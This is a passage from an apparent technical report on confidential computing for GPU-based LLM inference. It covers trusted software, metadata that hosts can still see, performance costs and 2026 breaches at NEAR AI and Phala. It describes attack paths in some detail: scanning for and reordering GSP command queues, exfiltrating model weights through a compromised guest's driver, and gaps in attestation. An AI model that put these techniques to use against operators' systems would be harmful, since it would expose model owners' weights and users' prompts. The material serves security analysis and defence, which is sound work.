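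Since the user-mode driver is closed-source, Gu and colleagues inferred this route for the weights from the keys and OpenSSL calls they saw. Two later experiments on newer Blackwell GPUs support their inference. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports 17,505 OpenSSL decryption calls, each handling about 517 KB, while 8.25 GiB moved from a GPU to the guest. If loading uses pieces of the same size, each GPU's 50 GB would take nearly 100,000 encryption calls. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) stopped the guest's copy of OpenSSL from using the CPU's encryption instructions, and transfer speed fell from 40.4 to 5.5 GB per second. OpenSSL therefore handles the weights in plaintext and belongs in the TCB.

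It is less clear how the GPU receives commands to launch GPU kernels. In Gu and colleagues' logs, the user-mode driver contacted the kernel-mode driver mainly for start-up, channels, keys and clean-up, while closed-source code handled the launches internally. The researchers speculate that the user-mode driver encrypts the settings for each launch and that SEC2 fetches and checks them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* instead attributes the extra launch delay to encrypted messages sent to the GSP. Those messages would have to pass through the kernel-mode driver, the only guest software that communicates with the GSP. The logs are more direct evidence, but they come from an H100 and older drivers, and Blackwell may work differently. If Blackwell uses the GSP for launches, the kernel-mode driver is involved throughout inference, not only during setup.

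### What the host can still see or change

Gu and colleagues examined six kinds of traffic across the PCIe link. The contents were mostly well protected, but the metadata often was not.

| Traffic | Protection | What the host can still see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel-mode driver's commands to the GSP | Encrypted contents | Queue positions, message headers and the order of commands |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Encrypted contents | Timing that hints at the size of a transfer |
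| Reports of memory faults | Encrypted contents | A pointer that moves with each new fault |
| Unified-memory operations | Encrypted commands, after a signed set-up stage | The set-up stage's queue and completion signals |
| Commands to erase memory | Signatures, but no encryption | The commands themselves, and forged completion signals |
| CUDA: weights, prompts and GPU kernels | Unknown, because the software is closed | Unknown |

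The GSP's command queue shows how an attacker could use such details. A table in shared memory lists the addresses of the queue's parts, and its first entry is the table's own address. The host can therefore find the table by scanning memory page by page for a value that matches the address where it is stored. It can then follow the queue and often guess a command's type from the length in its header. The host might also make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands by changing the queue's pointers, although the host cannot alter the commands' contents.

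The evidence on timing is weaker. The team recorded 4,394 transfers through the GSP during one guest's lifetime. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, so an observer could tell large transfers from small ones. The team did not recover any transferred data from the timing.

The unprotected completion signals for erasure could matter more, since the driver might treat GPU memory as wiped when it had not been. Gu and colleagues raise the possibility of tampering but do not demonstrate an attack. For unknown reasons, SEC2 can decrypt but not encrypt, so its signals to the driver are unprotected. Newer drivers have a separate encryption key for erasure commands but do not use it, and the team suspects that NVIDIA intends to use it later.

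None of the findings gives the host the weights or prompts in plaintext. The team reported all the findings to NVIDIA's product security team and recommended encrypting the queue information as well as the contents. The closed CUDA software is the largest gap in the analysis because it carries the most important data. It is also unclear which processor switches on GPU-CC and produces the attestation report, since NVIDIA's patents name SEC2 and a company talk names the FSP. This makes little difference to the developer, because both processors are inside the trusted boundary.

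### Why a compromised guest defeats the protection

Gu and colleagues write that the CVM "holds the full privileges required to configure the GPU" and conclude that any compromise of the CVM effectively undermines GPU-CC as well. The firewalls, encrypted buffers and session keys protect the guest and GPU from the host, but they do not protect the GPU from the guest.

An intruder with the OS kernel's privileges can take the weights in several ways. The intruder can copy them from guest memory while they load. Once they are in the GPU's protected region, the intruder can use the driver to order a copy engine to send them back. The copy engine encrypts them as required, but the guest holds the key, so the intruder can decrypt them and send them out over the network.

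An intruder who controls only the serving engine's process can do much the same, because the user-mode driver in that process has the keys to decrypt what the GPU returns.

Attestation would not reveal either theft, because an intruder can exploit a running program without changing any of the measured software. The GPU prevents a compromised guest from installing unsigned firmware or extracting the GPU's identity key, but an intruder can steal the weights without doing either.

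The developer also cannot remove the driver once the weights are in place. When the kernel-mode driver shuts the GPU down, it destroys the session keys. According to NVIDIA, a new session then cannot start until a reset has wiped the GPU. NVIDIA therefore tells operators to keep the driver loaded even when no program is using the GPU.

### Using several GPUs

The basic mode allows only one GPU per CVM, so the eight-GPU example needs a different one. On Hopper, the H100's generation, the developer would use Protected PCIe, which assigns all eight GPUs and the switches between them to one CVM. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that this mode encrypts traffic between the CPU and GPUs but not traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. The weights mostly stay in place during inference, but the GPUs constantly exchange intermediate results, which can reveal information about the prompts.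 Someone able to probe the NVLink connections could read those results.

Blackwell encrypts NVLink as well. It lets the host divide a group of GPUs into partitions of one, two, four or eight, so that several customers can share a server. Yin and Wang ran two CVMs at once on a server with eight B300s. Each CVM had two GPUs, and only those two were visible from inside it.

In this arrangement, the host also runs Fabric Manager, a program that sets up the partitions and the routes between GPUs. Yin and Wang found that a guest can check its GPUs and the apparent health of their connections. But attestation does not cover Fabric Manager, its configuration or the routing tables. Encryption should keep misdirected traffic unreadable, but the guest still has to trust the host to route traffic correctly.

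In both modes, the driver in one guest controls all the GPUs assigned to that guest, so an intruder there could collect every piece of the model and reassemble it.

### Direct access with TDISP and IDE

Two newer standards could remove the need for bounce buffers. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts the PCIe link in hardware. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) lets a guest lock a device's configuration, check its identity and firmware, and accept it into the guest's trusted area. The device can then read and write the guest's private memory directly.

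For an AI server, this would take OpenSSL off the path between the guest and GPU and speed up copying. It could also close many of the gaps in the table above, because the command queues would no longer have to be in memory that the host can read. Gu and colleagues attribute some of those gaps to the bounce-buffer design, which makes developers decide what to protect for each kind of traffic.

The TCB would gain a new component, the TEE Security Manager, which would manage the link's keys. It is firmware on a separate processor in AMD's design, and software in a protected CPU mode in Intel's and Arm's. According to the Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'tsm-for-6.19'*, Linux leaves the keys to this component so that a CVM can later use it to certify the device. The guest would also have to trust the GPU more, because direct access could potentially let a GPU with malicious firmware read or change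 the guest's private memory, while bounce buffers limit it to the pages that the guest has shared.

Linux support is arriving in stages. Version 6.19, released in February 2026, brought the first support for link encryption. That month, Kardashevskiy (2026, *PCI/TSM*) posted AMD patches for the second of four planned phases, in which the guest locks and accepts a device. Direct memory access comes in the third phase and full device attestation in the fourth. In March, Xu (2026, *PCI/TSM*) posted patches for Intel processors that covered only link encryption. Nertney and Mandakolathur list TDISP and IDE as an option for Blackwell with compatible processors, firmware and drivers. But the B200 and B300 systems that researchers measured in May and June 2026 still used bounce buffers.

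The driver still runs inside the guest. *coco/TSM*, a set of Linux patches for Arm processors from April 2026, tells testers of the new process to detach the device's driver, lock the device, accept it and then have Linux attach a driver again. On a GPU, that driver would still manage page tables and channels and could still have the GPU copy the weights. Only designs that end encryption inside the accelerator try to put the weights beyond the driver's reach.

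## Why fast inference keeps the vendor's driver and a full Linux

A developer who wants to trust less software could write a small GPU driver and run it on a small operating system. Hardly anyone who serves large models does this, and there are four common explanations: the GPU's interface is largely undocumented, fast inference requires the vendor's libraries, the driver and libraries are written for Linux, and customers want to run their existing applications. Each problem has a different remedy. Better documentation would help with the interface, for example, but not with a customer who refuses to change an application.

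### An undocumented interface

An independent driver would have to load the firmware, establish session keys, build page tables and create channels, and NVIDIA has never fully documented these steps. Outside researchers have pieced together some information about the H100, but it may soon be out of date because start-up and other details change between GPU generations.

NVIDIA also limits support for its own driver. Its *Hardware (Host) and Platform Software Requirements* ties support to a specific validated configuration, which includes the server model, the CPU's TEE, the type and number of GPUs, and the firmware. It warns that support status "changes quickly". Anyone maintaining a second driver would have to keep up with the same changes without NVIDIA's internal documents.

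AMD provides a rough test of this explanation because it publishes its kernel-mode driver, ROCm and millions of lines of register definitions. If secrecy were the main obstacle, small independent drivers should be common on AMD's GPUs. They are rare, and companies that serve models on AMD hardware generally run AMD's driver on Linux. The test is imperfect because AMD's firmware is closed and fewer people have a reason to write a driver for its GPUs. Still, it suggests that documentation would make alternatives easier to develop but wouldn't be enough to make them common.

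### Where the speed comes from

The case for the vendor's libraries is stronger. NVIDIA reports that two months of improvements to TensorRT-LLM, its inference library, cut the cost of running the open model gpt-oss-120b from $0.11 to $0.02 per million tokens, at 100 tokens per second for each user. Staying on the older version would have cost about five times as much, a much bigger penalty than most measurements of GPU-CC have found.

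The same is true on CPUs. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 2 7B on an Intel server with several software packages. Intel's extension for PyTorch was the fastest, while vLLM was 50% slower and the Hugging Face library was 100% slower. Intel publishes the extension's source code, so a vendor's tuned library can be fast without being closed.

But this is mainly a reason to keep the libraries and the tuned GPU kernels, which run in the serving engine's process or on the GPU. The kernel-mode driver usually takes no part in launching work on the GPU, at least with GPU-CC off, so a compiled matrix multiplication should run equally fast whichever kernel-mode driver set up its memory. The libraries still depend on the kernel-mode driver indirectly, because they call the user-mode driver, which relies on a private interface to the kernel-mode driver. NVIDIA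 normally ships the two drivers as a matched pair.

The software that supports links between GPUs is harder to replace. Eight GPUs sharing a model exchange partial results at almost every layer. On NVIDIA's GB200 system, NVLink carries this traffic at 1,800 GB per second. The driver has to map one GPU's memory into another's page tables and work with the software that sets up the routes between them. If the model is spread over several servers, the network cards also need to write directly into GPU memory, so the GPU driver, the network driver and Linux have to work together. A small driver for one GPU would need none of this, but it couldn't serve a 400-billion-weight model on eight H100s.

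### Why Linux comes with the driver

A driver relies on its operating system for memory, interrupts and access to the PCIe bus. NVIDIA's open kernel modules get these services by calling Linux kernel functions, so running the modules without Linux requires substitutes for those functions.

Vendors also test particular versions of Linux. In its release notes for confidential computing, NVIDIA (2025) lists Ubuntu 24.04 as the guest and names the kernel versions for the host. Hailu's *Implementing NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Lenovo ThinkSystem Servers* specifies Ubuntu for both host and guest, with an exact driver version. A developer who chooses another operating system gives up a combination that both the GPU maker and the server maker have tried.

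The chip itself does not require Linux, and NVIDIA also supplies drivers for Windows and FreeBSD. The applications are somewhat portable too. Chrapek and colleagues ran PyTorch and Llama 2 inside SGX, Intel's process-sized TEE, with no Linux kernel in the protected area. They used Gramine, a library operating system, which is a thin layer that intercepts a program's requests to the operating system. Gramine handles some requests itself and passes others to the untrusted host with added checks. This worked, but requests that Gramine had not fully implemented could slow the program considerably, which the researchers found difficult with complex workloads.

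Gramine does not run a GPU driver, so the experiment covers only the upper half of the stack. For that half, other software can provide the same services as Linux, with enough work.

### From process enclaves to whole virtual machines

SGX originally required programmers to divide an application into a protected part, called an enclave, and an unprotected part, and to rewrite the code at the boundary. Opening a file or using the network meant leaving the enclave and coming back, which took time. The enclave also had a limited amount of fast protected memory. Library operating systems such as Gramine removed most of the rewriting, but some difficulties remained.

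Intel's later TDX protects an entire virtual machine instead. Chrapek and colleagues could run ordinary Ubuntu in it, along with DeepSpeed, a framework that spreads a model over several processors, without adapting either. They found TDX considerably easier to use than SGX, especially for complex workloads. But the user has to trust everything in the virtual machine and set up disk encryption, which Gramine handles automatically.

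Cloud companies already rented out virtual machines, so the change suited them too. Vendors now advertise compatibility. Oracle lists "No code changes required" among the benefits of confidential computing. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says companies can protect a workload "with a few keystrokes". Superuser, the OpenInfra Foundation's online magazine, promotes confidential containers by advising readers to "keep your container images and Kubernetes workflows" (Kubernetes runs containers across many servers). Each group of confidential containers runs in its own small CVM, which still contains a Linux kernel.

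A serving engine can run unchanged in a GPU's confidential mode, but it may run much more slowly. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells confidential inference, found that on Blackwell GPUs confidential mode increased the delay between tokens by about 1% with an adapted engine. With an unadapted engine, the delay grew by about 30% when the GPU was busy computing and by more than 100% when there were few requests. Good performance therefore requires changes to the engine, but its maintainers can make them once for everybody. The same approach might work for a smaller trusted stack. If the stack accepted the same models and requests as vLLM, most customers would have little reason to care what software it contained.

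### How much GPU-CC slows inference

GPU-CC barely slows the arithmetic itself. Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication on a B300 at 0.998 times its normal speed. The slowdown comes from communication between the guest and the GPU, because each launch and each copy through the bounce buffers takes a fixed amount of extra time.

That is why small models tend to slow down more. Suppose GPU-CC adds one millisecond to every step. A small model that needs 5 milliseconds per step becomes 20% slower, while a large one that needs 50 milliseconds becomes 2% slower. Handling more requests at once also reduces the percentage slowdown, since each launch then does more work. Phala, a confidential computing company, reports up to 99% of normal performance on the H100 and H200, with the best results for larger models and longer sequences.

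Published results vary a lot:

| Source | Hardware | Model and load | Cost of GPU-CC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues (2024), quoted by Chugh | Hopper | LLM inference, most requests | Under 7% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | LLM inference, various batch and input sizes | 4–8% less throughput |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests arriving per second | 15.0% less throughput |
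| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests arriving per second | 17.5% less throughput |
| Yin and Wang | RTX PRO 6000 and B300 | LLM serving, before software changes | 13–27% less throughput |
| NVIDIA | B300 | Qwen3.5-397B, 4 to 256 requests at once | 1.0–7.5% less throughput |
| Tinfoil | Blackwell | Adapted and unadapted engines | About 1% to over 100% more delay between tokens |

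The early figure comes from a 2024 benchmark by Zhu and colleagues. Chugh's *GPU Confidential Computing* contrasts it with a 2025 study of training across several GPUs, which found a slowdown of up to 41 times. Such training moves large updates between GPUs at every step, so encryption constantly slows it down. Serving a model already in GPU memory moves far less data.

The H100 results with higher losses come from Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. They rented a Google Cloud machine with one H100 and ran each model with GPU-CC on and off. Their abstract gives throughput drops of 17.7% and 21.1%, but they divided the difference by the throughput with GPU-CC on. Dividing by the throughput with GPU-CC off, the usual way to calculate a loss, gives the 15.0% and 17.5% in the table.

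Their fixed-rate test also overloaded the server. Mistral requests arrived at 10 per second, but in a separate test with up to 100 requests in progress, the same GPU completed at most 1.54 per second. The reported wait for the first token averaged 280 seconds for Mistral even without GPU-CC. Most of that wait must have been time in a queue, so the throughput figures are more useful than the delays.

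In the separate test, Wang and colleagues started a new request whenever one finished. Losses ranged from about 10% to 17%, after the same correction. Qwen stopped gaining throughput at around 32 simultaneous requests with GPU-CC on and 40 with it off. At 32 requests, the median wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds with GPU-CC on and 2.9 seconds with it off. An operator who sized the service from a test at light load would miss this extra delay.

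Qwen slowed down more than Mistral despite being the larger model, which may be because it does less arithmetic per token. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights for each token, while Mistral uses all 7 billion. If the slowdown comes from a fixed overhead per launch, it would affect Qwen more because that overhead is larger relative to its arithmetic. Wang and colleagues did not profile the system closely enough to confirm this.

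### How software changes reduce the loss

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports a test on a model with 397 billion weights, close in size to the one in the earlier eight-GPU example. The performance loss averaged 3.9% across 14 combinations of prompt length and load. With prompts of 8,192 tokens, it never exceeded 3.6%. With prompts of 1,024 tokens, it rose from 2.0% at four simultaneous requests to 7.5% at 128, so more simultaneous requests do not always reduce the loss. NVIDIA's headline of "up to 98%" of normal performance describes the better cases.

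NVIDIA got these results with changes to SGLang and to FlashInfer, a library of GPU kernels:

- FlashInfer tries several GPU kernels and picks the fastest. In confidential mode its usual timers were unreliable for this, so the new version reads a clock on the GPU.
- SGLang copies each new token back to the CPU. GPU-CC can make the scheduler wait for that copy, so a separate worker now handles it.
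- SGLang groups more of its launches into CUDA graphs, recorded sequences that the GPU can replay without a separate launch for every kernel.

Yin and Wang, who work at Phala, had reached a similar diagnosis. In their tests, encrypted copies mostly queued one behind another, even when the engine requested them in parallel. Making worker threads wait for the copies recovered up to 92% of the lost performance, and all their changes together cut the 13–27% loss to single digits. These fixes probably explain much of the gap between their first measurements on the B300 and NVIDIA's.

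Neither set of changes removes the need to move data. Serving engines keep a record of each conversation, called the KV cache, to avoid reprocessing earlier text. When GPU memory runs short, an engine can move this record to the CPU and fetch it later. Yin and Wang found that GPU-CC could more than double the time needed to fetch it. Switching between models has the same problem on a larger scale, because the server has to encrypt a full set of weights each time. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Martínez Ibarra and colleagues that found faster switching and higher throughput with GPU-CC off.

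PipeLLM, a 2025 research system by Yifan Tan and colleagues, deals with such transfers by encrypting data early. It tracks which weights or cache entries the engine tends to fetch, predicts the next ones, and has the CPU encrypt them while the GPU is still computing. The encryption depends on a message counter that both ends share, so after a wrong prediction PipeLLM reorders the transfers or sends small dummy messages until the counters match. On an H100 without PipeLLM, Tan and colleagues measured throughput losses as high as 88.2% for a 66-billion-weight model that kept swapping data. With PipeLLM, losses stayed below 19.6% for models from 13 to 175 billion weights. The application needs no changes, but PipeLLM handles plaintext weights, so it becomes part of the TCB.

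### From lost throughput to cost per token

The cost of a million tokens is the server's hourly price divided by the number of tokens, in millions, that it produces in an hour. A loss in throughput therefore raises the cost of each token by a slightly larger percentage.

Take the Mistral test and assume that the machine costs $4 an hour:

1. With GPU-CC off, it produced 1,458.65 tokens per second, or 5.25 million an hour. A million tokens cost $0.76.
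2. With GPU-CC on, it produced 1,239.26 tokens per second, or 4.46 million an hour. A million tokens cost $0.90.
3. Throughput fell by 15.0%, and the cost per token rose by 17.7%.

The percentage does not depend on the assumed price, as long as the cloud company charges the same in both modes. If throughput falls by a fraction *L*, the cost rises by *L* / (1 − *L*). A 7.5% loss, NVIDIA's worst result, raises the cost by 8.1%. A 27% loss, Yin and Wang's worst result before their fixes, raises it by 37%. The calculation also assumes the server is always busy. A half-idle server could absorb the loss without extra hardware.

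Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15–25% more capacity as a starting point for similar machines with one H100. For a large model on Blackwell with current software, NVIDIA's results point to less than 10%.

### Inference without a GPU

Running the model on the CPU removes the GPU driver, its firmware and the CUDA libraries from the TCB, and using SGX also removes the Linux kernel. Chrapek and colleagues tested this with Llama 2 7B on an Intel processor with AMX, a built-in unit for matrix arithmetic. Compared with running directly on the machine, SGX, which has the smaller TCB, reduced throughput by 4.8–6.2%, and TDX reduced it by 5.5–10.7%. Part of the TDX slowdown came from virtualization itself, since a virtual machine with no protection was 1.8–5.4% slower.

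Every setup produced the 7B model's tokens comfortably faster than the 200 milliseconds per word that the researchers used as human reading speed. The 70B version of Llama 2 did not fit in the memory attached to one processor, and on two processors it missed the 200-millisecond target. TDX's overhead also rose to 12–24% on two processors, because the link between them has to encrypt everything it carries and the TDX software could not reliably keep data close to the processor using it.

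These percentages compare a CPU with itself, so a small overhead doesn't show how the CPU compares with a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues conclude that CPUs with AMX can be cheaper than confidential H100s in some cases. That makes the CPU a reasonable choice for a small model with modest traffic, but it doesn't help the developer whose model has 400 billion weights.

### Confidential Bare Metal

According to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report, NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal on 21 October 2026. It offers confidential computing without a virtual machine to developers of frontier models who rent dedicated servers from other companies. The developers manage the whole software stack. NVIDIA also extended its confidential computing support to Grace Blackwell NVL72 systems and to two eight-GPU systems from its newer Rubin generation. Google Cloud is adding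 support on its GB300 machines.

*Confidential AI Solutions* describes the product's customers as AI labs and model owners who "operate and verify the environment themselves", and places the infrastructure provider outside the trusted boundary. For a dedicated host that the tenant controls, NVIDIA says in its documentation, "The tenant's host software and administrators remain trusted."

This design removes the provider and its administrators from the TCB of an ordinary rented server, but it removes almost nothing from the TCB of a CVM, which already excludes the provider's host and hypervisor. Linux, the GPU driver, the CUDA libraries, the GPU firmware and the serving engine all stay. The virtual firmware is gone, but the physical server's firmware and the drivers for real disks and network cards presumably replace it.

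Confidential Bare Metal enlarges the TCB in one respect. It adds the host's administrators, because they control the machine that holds the plaintext weights. A developer that runs CVMs on its own hosts can shut those administrators out, so a developer worried about its own insiders would do better with a CVM.

Customers choose bare-metal servers for control and predictable speed. Lambda, a GPU cloud company that sells them, says frontier labs want consistent hardware behaviour and direct control of firmware, which virtualization can't guarantee. It also says some customers with sensitive inference want attestation of the full stack and no extra software layers. Removing the hypervisor simplifies the stack, but these customers still run a full Linux.

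Cohere, a Canadian AI company and an early adopter of Confidential Bare Metal, plans to bring it to Model Vault, its private inference service. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that Cohere also intends to publish the service's full serving stack so that independent auditors can check that it does not log, export or leak data. An audit of that stack would cover the inference engine but not NVIDIA's closed user-mode driver or firmware.

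### Technical necessity or economics

Some of this dependence looks more like a business decision than a limit of the hardware. Google designs its own AI accelerators, called TPUs, and its own Arm-based CPU, Axion, so it has the kind of documents and source code for them that outsiders lack for NVIDIA's chips. Yet TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that Google's first confidential TPU system uses AMD host processors. According to TechRadar, the likely reason is that Google's audited confidential software runs only on x86 processors, the type that AMD and Intel make. If so, even a company that controls the whole design chose to build around software it had already audited.

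NVIDIA's licence terms give customers another reason to keep its driver. In the licence it updated in September 2026, NVIDIA defines its confidential computing product as its attestation software used with its own data-centre driver and CUDA toolkit. Small independent drivers exist, but a customer who used one would not be using the product NVIDIA sells and supports, however well the driver worked.

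The economic explanation fits Linux and application compatibility best, because Gramine can stand in for Linux on the CPU and engine maintainers have already changed their code to suit GPU-CC. Cost also helps explain why the vendor's driver stays. NVIDIA spreads the cost of supporting each new GPU over all its customers, while an independent team would repeat the work for the few who care about a small TCB. But the explanation fits the driver less well, because connections between many GPUs in confidential mode may also depend on details that only NVIDIA knows. Outsiders can't replace the firmware however much they spend, because the GPU accepts only images that NVIDIA has signed.

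To help settle the question, researchers could run the same model, compiled GPU kernels and load on one eight-GPU server, changing only the driver and operating system. If the small stack came within a few percent of the speed of NVIDIA's, speed would no longer be a reason to keep the large one. If it were much slower, profiling could show whether the slowdown came from GPU links, GPU kernel launches or something that more engineering would fix.

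The maintenance record would matter as much as the first result. Any large AI company could afford a small driver that takes three engineers a month to update for each GPU generation, but it couldn't rely on one that stops working for a year after every firmware change. A team with full documentation could show how much of that delay is due to the vendor's secrecy.

Large developers could afford to test whether a smaller software stack can run inference as fast. If it ran 15% slower, a company spending $100 million a year on inference would pay nearly $18 million more for the same number of tokens. The company could hire a sizeable driver team for that amount to make the smaller stack faster.

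## How flaws in the trusted software have exposed protected workloads

Three attacks on confidential computing services in 2026 started outside Linux and the GPU driver, even though these make up most of the trusted code. One came through a serving engine, one reached a server that its operator had left in a developer mode, and one exploited a flaw in a cloud company's management interface. GPU drivers have a bad security record, but mostly on phones and ordinary computers, where attackers have more reason to target them.

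### GPU drivers as a target

Google recorded nine zero-days (flaws exploited before a fix existed) that attackers used in 2023 to gain higher privileges on Android phones. Four of the nine were in GPU drivers.

Android confines each app to a sandbox that blocks access to most of the system. But apps need the GPU to draw on the screen, so the sandbox lets them call the GPU driver. An attacker who controls one app and wants to take over the whole phone can reach few other privileged programs. The drivers' large share of the zero-days therefore reflects how easily apps can reach them as well as how many mistakes they contain.

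In 2025 the French security company Quarkslab found two flaws in the open kernel modules of NVIDIA's Linux driver. An ordinary program could trigger both, and Quarkslab combined them to read and write the OS kernel's memory. NVIDIA fixed both flaws later that year.

NVIDIA and AMD regularly publish bulletins that list driver flaws with severity scores, but these counts and scores are a poor guide to the risk for an AI server. NVIDIA's bulletins list flaws in its Windows and Linux drivers alongside those in vGPU, software that divides one GPU among several virtual machines. The scores are also based on an ordinary computer, where the attacker may be another user of the same machine.

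### Which driver flaws matter in a CVM

Several kinds of flaw matter less in the earlier example, where one developer runs one model in the CVM and no other customer shares its driver. On a shared machine, a driver that fails to erase memory between programs can expose one customer's data to another, but in this CVM it can only expose the developer's data to the developer's own software. Flaws in the host's part of vGPU are outside the boundary, and flaws that only crash the driver give a hostile cloud company no new power.

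An attacker can use flaws that raise a program's privileges, like the two that Quarkslab found, only after taking control of a program. An attacker who controls the serving engine doesn't need them. They are more useful to someone who controls only a small helper program, such as a log collector. The image builder can reduce that risk by denying helper programs access to the GPU's device files, so that they cannot call the driver.

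The most serious flaw would be one that the host could trigger. If the driver mishandled one of the queue pointers or completion signals that the host can alter, the host might gain control of the guest without attacking the engine. An ordinary severity score could easily fail to reflect this risk, because on most computers the host is trusted. Linux's drivers for virtual disks and network cards carry the same risk. None of the incidents below involved such a flaw.

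### NEAR AI's serving engine

NEAR AI sells access to open models that run inside TEEs. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), an attacker used a flaw in the SGLang serving engine to run code on one inference server, and from there reached other parts of the company's infrastructure. The attacker downloaded the names, email addresses and other account details of about 100 users, and took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older system outside the TEE.

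On 8 November 2026, the attacker could also have watched users' requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode. NEAR AI found no sign that the attacker had opened stored conversations or uploaded files.

The company's report mentions only the SGLang flaw. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) identifies two further weaknesses, found using NEAR AI's public code. SGLang has an administrative function that replaces a model's weights while the engine is running, which an attacker could misuse to run code. An administrator's password is supposed to protect the function, but NEAR AI's configuration never set one. The only remaining barrier was NEAR AI's own proxy, the program that decrypts requests and passes them to the engine, and a flaw in the proxy let an outside request through.

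The attacker did not have to break Linux, the GPU driver or the TEE. NEAR AI says confidential computing "does not protect against a vulnerability in the software running inside the environment", and NVIDIA excludes the same threat from its guarantees.

The server held no secret weights because NEAR AI serves open models. With a proprietary model, the attacker's code would have run alongside plaintext weights and the keys for the encrypted link to the GPU.

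A server that runs one fixed model does not need to replace its weights while running. Removing that function from the engine would have closed this route, regardless of the operating system's size. The case is therefore a stronger argument for shrinking the engine, which the developer controls, than for shrinking Linux.

The attack also tests how much publishing code helps. NEAR AI publishes its code and configurations, and teemoon, a company that makes an Android app for the service, has reviewed every NEAR AI image since July. Miller reports that teemoon noted in August, months before the attack, that SGLang's control functions required no password, and in September that only the proxy blocked outside requests to them. But teemoon's reviewers missed the function that could run code and the flaw in the proxy. A reviewer can catch a missing password without understanding hundreds of thousands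 of lines of code, while finding the other two flaws would have taken a much closer reading.

### Phala's server in developer mode

An experiment by the security company Dragos revealed the second November case. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that Dragos planted unique web links and login credentials in about two million prompts between July and November. It sent the prompts to AI services and watched for anyone who used the links or credentials. Each one appeared only in its prompt, so any use of it meant that someone had read that prompt.

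Dragos found that attackers had been stealing data from three inference providers. The earliest theft began in mid-July, and none of the providers knew until the researchers told them. At the provider with the largest breach, the stolen data included requests the provider had rejected before any model ran, so the attacker was copying incoming traffic before it reached a serving engine or a GPU.

OpenRouter is a gateway that passes customers' requests to many providers. In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), the company says it dropped three providers after its own investigation. It also removed 125 model endpoints from its Zero Data Retention list of services that promise not to store prompts. According to Miller, the dropped providers apparently included Phala, which runs all its inference in TEEs.

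Miller argues that a properly used TEE should have stopped the theft. But the breached Phala server was running in a developer bypass mode, and the attacker also had to break into a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE's protection. Kang (2026) likewise says in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* that the attacker could read requests even though the TEE hardware worked as designed.

Warnings about Phala's use of development software had already appeared. In August, *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (Bednar, 2026) traced how prompts travel through Venice, which resells private inference. The user's computer encrypts each prompt for a gateway that Phala operates inside a TEE. The gateway decrypts the prompt and sends it over protected connections to a second machine and then to a GPU server. Each of these machines handles the prompt in plaintext, so the TCB for prompts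 includes the software on all of them.

Bednar found that the gateway ran a development image and built its code at start-up, partly from files saved earlier, so its measurement did not identify the exact program that would handle the prompts. Miller writes that Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had also reported that Phala's production traffic passed through software in a development bypass mode. Neither warning shows that the same machine was involved in the later breach.

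Phala had suffered a different attack in June. According to its *Post-Mortem* (2026), its cloud management interface did not check permissions properly, which let an attacker change other customers' confidential virtual machines. Phala fixed the flaw, reversed the changes and banned the accounts involved.

The November breaches don't show that TEEs make a service less safe. Miller notes that TEE-based providers handle at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that pass through OpenRouter each day, yet one of the three breached providers used TEEs, which is more than their share of traffic would suggest. But a company's traffic is a poor measure of its chance of being attacked, and with only three cases, one badly configured service is enough to produce this result.

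### Gaps in what attestation checks

In both November cases, the TEE hardware worked. Several audits have looked for the same problem before an attacker found it, and their results suggest it is common.

Daniel Kang's research group audited six TEE-based inference systems for *Attested Code, Unattested Behavior* and found nine recurring classes of failure. Kang gives three examples in which a user's checks could pass even though the service had not done what the user approved:

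- The service ran a different model from the one requested.
- Nothing checked the generation settings, which affect how the model chooses its words.
- The evidence did not show that the CPU and the GPU had taken part in the same inference.

The first two mainly threaten the correctness of answers, while the third can threaten both correctness and secrecy. A user might receive valid reports from a CVM and from a genuine GPU in confidential mode while the CVM sends the prompt to some other GPU. Kang adds that an approved program could return the right answer and still log the prompt to the untrusted host.

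A related gap appears in dstack, an open-source framework for deploying applications in TEEs that both NEAR AI and Phala build on. Phala's *dstack security update attestation pipeline hardening* lists, among planned improvements, a start-up check that the GPU is in confidential mode. Until dstack has that check, an operator or customer has to confirm the GPU's mode another way.

Settings can weaken security even when the code is exactly as approved. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit of a system that Meta, WhatsApp's owner, built to process messages with AI on AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs. The auditors found 28 issues, including eight high-severity ones that could have let an attacker bypass the privacy guarantees. In one of those eight, Meta had left some configuration data out of the attestation measurement,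 so someone could alter that data without changing the fingerprint that users check.

SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that an attacker could also divert a connection from a genuine TEE to a compromised machine without the user noticing. The attack targets attested TLS, which adds attestation to the encrypted connections used across the web. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The affected systems include WhatsApp's.

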